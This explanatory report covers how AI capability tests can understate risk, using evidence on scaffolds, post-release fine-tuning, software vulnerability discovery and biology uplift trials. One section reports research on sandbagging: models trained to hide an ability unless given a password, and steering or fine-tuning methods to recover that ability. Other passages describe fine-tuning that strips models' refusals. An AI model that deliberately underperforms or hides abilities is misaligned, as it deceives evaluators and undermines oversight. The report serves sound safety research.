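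On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted, before collecting any data, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. But on the harder questions, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from planning. Part of the difference between scaffolds may come from the tools, since the simplest scaffold used a different web search method.

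METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much less to gain from changing scaffolds. It compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for programming. The specialised scaffolds did not increase the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could finish. So a poor scaffold can hide much of a model's capability, but testers who already have a good one may gain little by switching.

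### Improvements found after release

A model can also become more capable after it has been tested. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed early methods of improving a trained model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose among many attempted answers. To compare these methods, they expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. They called this measure, which is similar to Anthropic's effective compute, the compute-equivalent gain.

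Training a checker to judge each step of a mathematical solution, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Training a model with about 200 times as much compute had raised the score by 20 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the checker raised the score as much as using about 8 times the compute would (200^(8/20)).

Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods for improving a model after its original training. Most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a group that could never afford to train a leading model could still make one more capable. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers might need a safety buffer for this reason.

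The figures are rough. Each one applies to a single benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results. Their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics test, which suggests that it does not work for very large improvements. Many of the methods have also since become standard in how companies build models, so nobody could get the same gains from them again.

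A reply to the LessWrong forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the elicitation gap has probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The reply's author thinks reinforcement learning now brings out much of the ability that was once easy to miss, but accepts that models may still underperform on messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, gives this view some support. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They fine-tuned one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

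After fine-tuning, the model's score on one set of biology questions rose from zero to above the expert baseline of about 20%. But the original model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so much of the increase came from removing the refusals. Fine-tuning improved hacking little, and the original model had never refused those tasks. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version failed all the longer simulated attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

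Wallace and colleagues think hacking scores barely moved because the model already had so much training as an agent. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which extra hacking practice did not fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's High capability level in both fields. Still, the researchers used simple scaffolds and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so a determined outsider might do better.

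Later improvements can also take a released model past a crossing without anyone training a new one. Suppose the crossing for hacking is at eight-hour tasks, and a company that tests with 2.5 million tokens per task finds that its model can do two-hour tasks. The model seems to be two doublings short of the crossing. But if it gains as much from extra tokens as AISI's frontier estimate suggests, anyone willing to pay for 50 million tokens per task could already get it to do 14-hour tasks. If that is too expensive for most attackers today, they will be able to reach the crossing with the same model once prices fall far enough.

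A company that runs a model on its own computers can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model's own capabilities have not changed.

When a capability is harmful at first and helpful later, the same gap causes the opposite mistake. In the earlier hospital example, managers who underestimated how many wrong doses the software could catch might reject it even though it was already good enough to make patients safer.

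### Models that hide an ability

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously.

To study the problem without natural examples, researchers build models with a known hidden ability by training them to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared several recovery methods. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. When the hidden ability was writing code, only fine-tuning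 worked.

Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works. They set the model's internal activity in a chosen direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, whereas the earlier attempts had pushed the activity in that direction. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way to the honest one, then rose sharply. This helps explain why the earlier attempts failed, since a push that stops short of that point has almost no effect.

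They measured success as the share of the hidden ability that a method recovered. If a model scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the 10% to 86% has recovered 95% of the difference. Results slightly above 100% mean the model did a little better than it had with the password.

| Hidden ability | Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, 11 models | New steering method | 94% to 101% |
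| Multiple-choice questions, 11 models | Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Multiple-choice questions, 11 models | Adding random noise | 0% to 3% |
| Writing code, three models specialised in code | New steering method | 92% to 105% |
| Writing code, one general model | New steering method | 39% |
| Multiple-choice questions, circuit-broken model | New steering method | −11% |
| Multiple-choice questions, circuit-broken model | Fine-tuning | 19% at most |

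The circuit-broken model had a second layer of protection, which disrupted its internal activity again at every step and so undid any fixed correction. With the password it did almost as well as the original model, so it still had the ability. When Le and colleagues repeated the experiment on a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, their method at first seemed to recover 89%, judged only by which answer the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35%.

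The new method worked with two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers from the model. These examples did not have to come from the dangerous subject, and ones from school science could bring back hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. But they did have to involve the same kind of hiding. A correction based on models instructed to hide an ability recovered about 0% when training had caused the hiding.

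Testers of a real system may have no honest examples, or no way of telling which ones are honest. Fine-tuning usually requires correct answers, which testers may not have for a task that no person has done. The experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether these methods could reverse sandbagging that a model began on its own.

Testers can look for other kinds of evidence. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which might reveal an intention to do badly on the tests. It also relied on OpenAI's statements about how well the tests had drawn out the model's abilities, and outsiders would find those statements hard to check.

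### Adding a fixed margin

If the elicitation gap were constant, a company could correct for it. For example, if it knew its tests always understated task length by a factor of seven, it could multiply every result by seven.

AISI's data suggest that such a correction would soon be out of date. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so among models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Using the smaller limit, AISI had earlier estimated that task length in hacking doubled every 4.7 months, which is equivalent to growing about 5.9 times in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, task length would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17 times in a year. A gap that began as a factor of seven would then reach about 20 after a year, so a company still multiplying by seven would underestimate its newest model's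 task length by a factor of almost three.

Other parts of the gap seem to be shrinking. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the ten attempts than older models did. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with the long attempt. A margin based on older models' gains from repeated attempts would therefore be too large for these newer models, while one based on older models' gains from higher token limits could be too small.

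*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found another widening gap, between models' effective dangerous capability before and after removing the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. The study tested models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. It estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on questions related to weapons and hacking by the share of dangerous requests it complied with.

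In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. If every model's compliance rose from 5% to 95%, the smallest model's score on the combined measure would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The increase would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

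This gap is in the models' willingness to answer, because removing the safeguards hardly changed how many questions they answered correctly. The multiple-choice questions revealed the models' knowledge both before and after the removal, so the widening gap is not evidence that tests miss a growing share of what models can do. It does show how testing only the safeguarded version can mislead forecasters. The combined measure stays close to zero at almost every size, so extending that trend would lead them to expect no danger from larger models, even though the models' knowledge was growing.

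Measuring the gap for each new model is better than assuming a fixed margin. AISI now tests models at several token limits and checks whether their results are still improving at the highest one. It is also trying to predict the results of runs that use a lot of compute from runs that use less. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists that year, calls for more precise measurement of risk so that developers need smaller safety margins.

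Even a careful measurement of this kind covers only the methods testers have tried, not techniques invented later. It is also reliable only if the model is making an effort. In Le and colleagues' largest model, the password made a difference of 98 percentage points. A margin wide enough to cover that difference would classify almost every model as dangerous, including those that really are weak.

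## How defenders move the crossing: the case of software vulnerabilities

If the reversal depends on how people use a model, even a perfect measurement of the model's capabilities would not locate it. In software security, for example, AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws in a program, but it can also help the program's developers find and fix those flaws first. Better models could therefore make software either safer or less safe. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives a formula for determining which effect is larger.

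### Flaws that only attackers know

Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find A of them, and defenders put in enough to find D. If each side finds a random selection, the defenders will miss any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is then

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula uses the smaller of two numbers in both places because nobody can find more than N flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't know about.

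If better AI raises both sides' effort equally, to x, the formula becomes S = x(1 − x/N). In a program with 1,000 flaws, when each side has found 100, attackers hold 90 that defenders have missed. That number peaks at 250 when each side has found 500, falls back to 90 at 900, and reaches zero at 1,000. If today's effort is 100, risk rises until effort reaches 500 and drops below today's level once effort passes 900. The hospital software follows the same pattern, in which better AI is first harmful and then helpful.

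The peak comes at N/2 because extra effort has two opposite effects. When attackers find another flaw, it is unknown to defenders with probability 1 − x/N, and when defenders find another, attackers already have it with probability x/N. The two effects balance when each side has found half the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern in any kind of conflict:

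- An attack at any one point fails if the defender has fully covered that point. A patched flaw, for example, is useless to attackers.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and it achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missiles fired at a warship probably do not meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the defender launched enough to cover every path. More missiles on both sides would then favour only the attacker.

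Software may not meet the formula's assumptions, which are that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that the two sides' finds are unrelated, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the last two does not change the basic pattern, and that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. But they expect AI to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear.

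The formula also covers only one kind of attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a Verizon report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and through misused credentials, such as passwords, in 22%. Even if AI made zero-days rare, attackers could still get in with misused credentials.

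### What slow patching does to the curve

In the formula, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it. In reality, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves this step out, but a simple extension can include it. Let p be the share of their finds that defenders patch in time, and suppose attackers can use the rest as freely as if no defender had found them. With equal effort, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

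S = x(1 − px/N), for x up to N

Risk now peaks at x = N/(2p) and, if today's effort is 100, falls back to today's level at x = N/p − 100. Each point exists only if it comes before x reaches N, when there are no flaws left to find. The table gives the results for 1,000 flaws.

| Share patched in time (p) | Usable flaws today | Turning point | Usable flaws at the peak | Crossing point | Usable flaws once both sides have found everything |
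|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 500 | 250 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 90.5 | 526 | 263 | 953 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 92 | 625 | 313 | none | 200 |
| 0.6 | 94 | 833 | 417 | none | 400 |
| 0.4 | 96 | none | – | none | 600 |

At p = 0.8, most finds lead to a timely patch, but risk never falls back to today's level. However good the search becomes, attackers can still use the fifth of the flaws that nobody patches in time. Those 200 flaws are more than twice as many as they can use today. Risk returns to today's level only if p is at least N/(N + 100), or about 0.91. If p is below 0.5, risk never reverses, and every improvement in AI makes the software less safe.

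The number of flaws matters just as much. If the program had 10,000 flaws instead of 1,000, the earliest possible turning point would move from 500 to 5,000. For risk to return to today's level, defenders would also have to patch in time 99% of the flaws they found, because even a small share of 10,000 flaws is a lot to leave unpatched.

Neither N nor p is a property of the AI model, so a company could measure its model's hacking ability perfectly and still not know whether the next improvement would raise or lower risk. The answer could differ even between two programs that people search for vulnerabilities with the same model. For example, a browser that updates itself might be past the turning point, while a factory controller that nobody updates might not have one.

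Defenders can also change both p and N. If they raise p from 0.8 to 0.95, the turning point moves from 625 to 526, and a crossing point appears where there was none. They can lower N by removing unneeded code or by writing new code in programming languages that rule out common mistakes.

### Overlap as a sign of the turn

The turn comes when defenders have found half of the flaws attackers find if p = 1, or patched half of them if p is lower. This holds even if one side consistently finds, say, three times as many flaws as the other. So an observer who could measure the overlap between the two sides' finds would not need to know N to locate the turn.

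Attackers do not publish what they find, so researchers count how often two people independently report the same flaw to the software's developers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious, and found duplicate reports for 12.7%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

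These rates are probably too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so researchers can observe duplicates only for a short time. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one. Counts of reports also don't directly measure discoveries that people keep secret.

AI may have raised the overlap since then, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the oss-security discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Another participant had sent about a dozen reports to a major project and seen little evidence of duplicates. PentesterLab (2026) describes an automated bug hunter whose 126 reported finds included 35 duplicates, or 28%. Even if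 overlap has risen from about an eighth to about a third, it is still below half, so software is still on the part of the curve where better AI raises risk.

Experiments suggest that overlap depends heavily on the code and on who is searching. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten small, cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that a security company's AI had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and all ten models together found 85. The best result was 24 out of 24 for flaws in JavaScript but 28 out of 45 for those in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. Real searchers also have to work out which files to examine, so their overlap would probably be lower.

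It may be lower still for flaws that the strongest models find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted-access model. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

High overlap can also mislead. Suppose 200 of a program's 1,000 flaws are easy to find and the other 800 are beyond current models. As both sides search, the number of flaws known only to attackers rises to 50 and then falls to zero, by which point both sides have found all 200 and the overlap is 100%. When a stronger model brings the other 800 within reach, the number known only to attackers climbs to 200, four times the first peak. But the overlap never drops below about 60%, because the old flaws still count. An overlap above half therefore doesn't prove that the turn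 has passed. Counting only recent finds would avoid this mistake, but it would not show in advance that a second group of flaws existed.

### Firefox

The best evidence that defenders can get past the peak comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 would include fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's previous search, with Claude Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) adds that 180 of the 271 were high severity. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

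Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen, which is some evidence against a further group of flaws that only stronger models can find. It argued that Firefox's code is complex but simple enough for people to reason about. If so, the total number of flaws, N, is fixed, and the share Mozilla has found is growing quickly.

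A few weeks later, however, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Finding 271 flaws shows that D has increased, but it does not reveal N, because those 271 could be most of the flaws or a small part of them. It would be a better sign if a repeat search with an equally strong model found far fewer.

Mozilla warned that if AI writes more of the code, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study a similar problem for attacks on AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They prove that defenders will eventually block every attack in a finite set if each remaining attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If the set keeps growing, some attack may be open at every moment even if defenders eventually block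 each one.

Public records do not yet show software running out of flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the code, developers were learning of serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, so the searches were evidently finding flaws that people had missed for years.

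### The backlog of fixes

Mozilla could fix the flaws quickly because it owned the code and had the staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. But many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, who may suddenly receive far more reports than they can handle.

The backlog of unfixed flaws can get large. By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to outside maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%.

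Other programmes did much better. The last two columns of this table show where risk would turn and cross in the 1,000-flaw example if p equalled each programme's share of fixes.

| Source of the reports | Share fixed | Turning point | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google | 94% | 532 | 964 |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into developers' own work (within 90 days) | 71% | 704 | none |
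| FuzzingBrain, selected reports | 58% | 862 | none |
| Anthropic, after a firm had reviewed the reports | 25% | none | none |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 5% | none | none |

These shares are only rough guides to p. Maintainers may still fix many of the vulnerabilities Anthropic recently reported, and Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the software they covered and in the severity and validity of their reports. But the range of shares is wide enough to include every outcome in the model, from a turn slightly past the halfway point to no turn.

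A fix also has to reach users. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. In companies, a patch can take over six months to reach 90% of employees' computers. If developers fix 94% of the flaws they find and users install 80% of those fixes in time, p is about 0.75, well below the 0.91 needed for risk to return to today's level.

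Slow installation does more damage when attackers can learn from the patch itself. Mythos Preview has used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. Suppose each side has found 500 flaws and p is 0.8. Attackers can then use 300. Users have not yet patched another 50 that only defenders have found. If published patches reveal those 50, attackers can use 350. Bagnall concludes that it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time.

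### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to give defenders time to find and patch flaws before any public release of Mythos Preview through an early-access group called Project Glasswing, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026).

The formula supports this reasoning. With 1,000 flaws and perfect patching, if attackers and defenders each go from finding 100 flaws to finding 500, the number attackers can use rises from 90 to 250. If only defenders reach 500, it falls from 90 to 50. If attackers then reach 500 while defenders move on to 900, the number stays at 50, so risk never goes through the peak.

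With p = 0.8, the same head start is much less effective. Usable flaws first fall from 92 to 60 but rise to 140 when attackers catch up. Early access lowers the peak, but risk still ends up higher than before.

The head start may also be short. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison, in which GLM 5.3 developed complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. On security benchmarks generally, downloadable models match the scores of closed ones after about eight months. In a sample of reports to one disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, so four months is about enough for one round of repairs.

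Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, doubts that the restriction was necessary. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that he used two of Anthropic's cheaper public models to find eight flaws in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If attackers could already do as well with public models, keeping Mythos Preview from the public would mainly hold back defenders outside the project. But two matches are weak evidence of how many of the 271 Firefox flaws a cheaper model would have found. Simecek and colleagues' results suggest that small models can find many known flaws when shown the right files, which is easier than finding them unaided.

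### When repair is the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI moves the main difficulty for defenders from finding flaws to checking reports, writing patches and shipping them. Better search will then do little for defenders who cannot fix the flaws they have already found.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this as a queue. Suppose a company can fix 100 flaws a month and currently finds 40. If AI doubles the rate of discovery to 80, the company can keep up. If AI triples it to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a month. When there are too many reports, staff also get worse at choosing which flaws to fix first, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones.

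The overload could be temporary. If nobody added new flaws, discoveries would slow as the old ones ran out, and the company would eventually clear its queue. But developers keep adding flaws as they change the software, so in the long run the company has to repair flaws faster than it creates them, however quickly AI finds them.

The effect of rules that protect maintainers from bad reports can also reverse. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws, and some now demand a working demonstration because AI has flooded them with worthless reports. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, find that such rules reduce a software company's profit when sorting reports is cheap and raise it when sorting is expensive. The rules save work, but they drive away some skilled researchers and do nothing to stop attackers. They treat the threshold's existence as the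 real-world finding, but write that its location "depends on numbers only the model defines". The same caution applies to the figures of 500 and 900 in the example here.

A different model reverses the shape of the curve. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, assume that attackers keep gathering around each flaw until defenders patch it. In their model, the average number of attacks on a flaw is finite only if defenders both discover and patch flaws faster than the group of attackers grows.

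In the paper's example, each attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.40, and attackers finish and leave at a rate of 0.25, so the group of attackers grows at 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. Both rates exceed the group's growth rate, and the average flaw suffers 34 attacks. If AI doubles both sides' abilities, attackers draw in others twice as fast but leave no sooner, so the group grows at 0.55. Defenders now discover flaws at 0.50, which is slower than the group grows. The average number of attacks becomes infinite because a few flaws that take very long to discover attract enormous numbers of attacks.

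Putting smaller improvements into the same formula shows what happens in between.

| AI's effect on both sides' abilities | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| 1.2 times | 18 |
| 1.5 times | 34 |
| 1.67 times or more | infinite |

AI now helps at first and harms later, with a turn at about 1.2 and a crossing at about 1.5. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers eventually run out of flaws that defenders have missed, but here new flaws keep appearing and the number of attackers has no limit. The infinite average depends on the unlimited number of attackers, and it does not occur in the paper's second model, in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

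Records of real attacks do not show which model is closer to the truth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found that the median time from disclosure to first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80. Lbath and colleagues found no such trend in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. They suggest that defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more severe flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale. Only the first explanation would mean that defenders are coping with stronger AI on both sides, since under the second they have not yet had to.

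## Whether a measured capability tells us the risk: the case of biology

AI companies test their models on biology because a model that knows enough might help someone start an epidemic. To act on such a test, a company needs to forecast when models will reach a given score and how much more likely an epidemic becomes once they do. Researchers have collected both kinds of forecast and checked the first against events. They have checked the second only in part, by measuring how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Models reached the score earlier than forecasters expected, but AI helped people less than forecast.

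### The forecast of the score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. The experts then estimated the risk again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

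The test covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025. These participants were wrong by at least five years, and most recent forecasts of AI test scores have also underestimated progress.

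Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk for 2028 was now 1.5%. But an expert who expected this result after 2030, and was asked to imagine it happening in early 2026, would probably infer that AI was advancing much faster than expected. Part of the increase may therefore reflect other abilities the expert would then expect by 2028, rather than the virology skill itself.

A later survey somewhat supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters some months after o3 had matched the virologists. The forecasters' median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. They evidently did not think the risk had risen fivefold, though the comparison is loose because the panels were different and individual answers varied enormously.

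### Novices in a laboratory

A model's high score on a knowledge test matters for misuse mainly if the model also provides uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI model than people without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured uplift, run by the nonprofit Active Site.

Researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The scientists who graded the results did not know which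 group a sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The paper also gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
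| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant. But one such result among several comparisons is weak evidence. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

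Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned, which pooled the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely raises the success rate modestly, but the range includes the possibilities that it has no effect or slightly lowers it.

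### What nine successes can exclude

For the main result, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without. That ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not refute the forecasters' view of how much AI multiplies success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

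The trial refutes the forecast of how many people would succeed. If 27% of novices with AI could finish in eight weeks, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Based on the same counts, the largest plausible gain from AI is about 7 percentage points, less than half the 15 the forecasters expected.

But that limit applies to eight weeks of work, and someone planning an attack might take a year. Suppose 20% of novices could complete the tasks in a year without AI. If AI multiplied their success rate by 2.62, the top of the confidence interval, 52% would complete them. A trial in which almost everyone runs out of time cannot rule out a large effect on people who have more time.

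### Why the score ran ahead of the help

The errors in the two forecasts go in opposite directions.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would match the top team of virologists | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices finishing the core tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices finishing them with AI as well | 27% | 5.2% |

Part of the second error came from overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI. The 17 virologists in the survey did worst, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. Those figures imply that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, so their main mistake was the 30% forecast. The superforecasters, at 8% and 16%, were much closer on success without AI but expected AI to double it.

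The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering a question and helping a beginner. Experts write the test questions in technical terms and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out an important detail, fail to notice a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

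AI helps much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A company that measured uplift this way would get a very different result from one that ran a laboratory trial, even with similar models and people.

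Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, argues in a post for METR (2026) that trials may also understate the real effect. Participants can be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. This is another example of the elicitation gap, caused partly by users. Righetti still thinks the trial indicates a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores alone.

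### Stronger models since the trial

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best new evidence is a reanalysis of the original trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

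They concentrated on the cloning task, which began with choices that participants could work out on a computer. The original records showed that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but according to the notebooks, many of them had also asked for the wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original records. The lower figure had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

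The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Newer models also give better answers to badly written prompts. Both findings suggest that a new trial could show more uplift.

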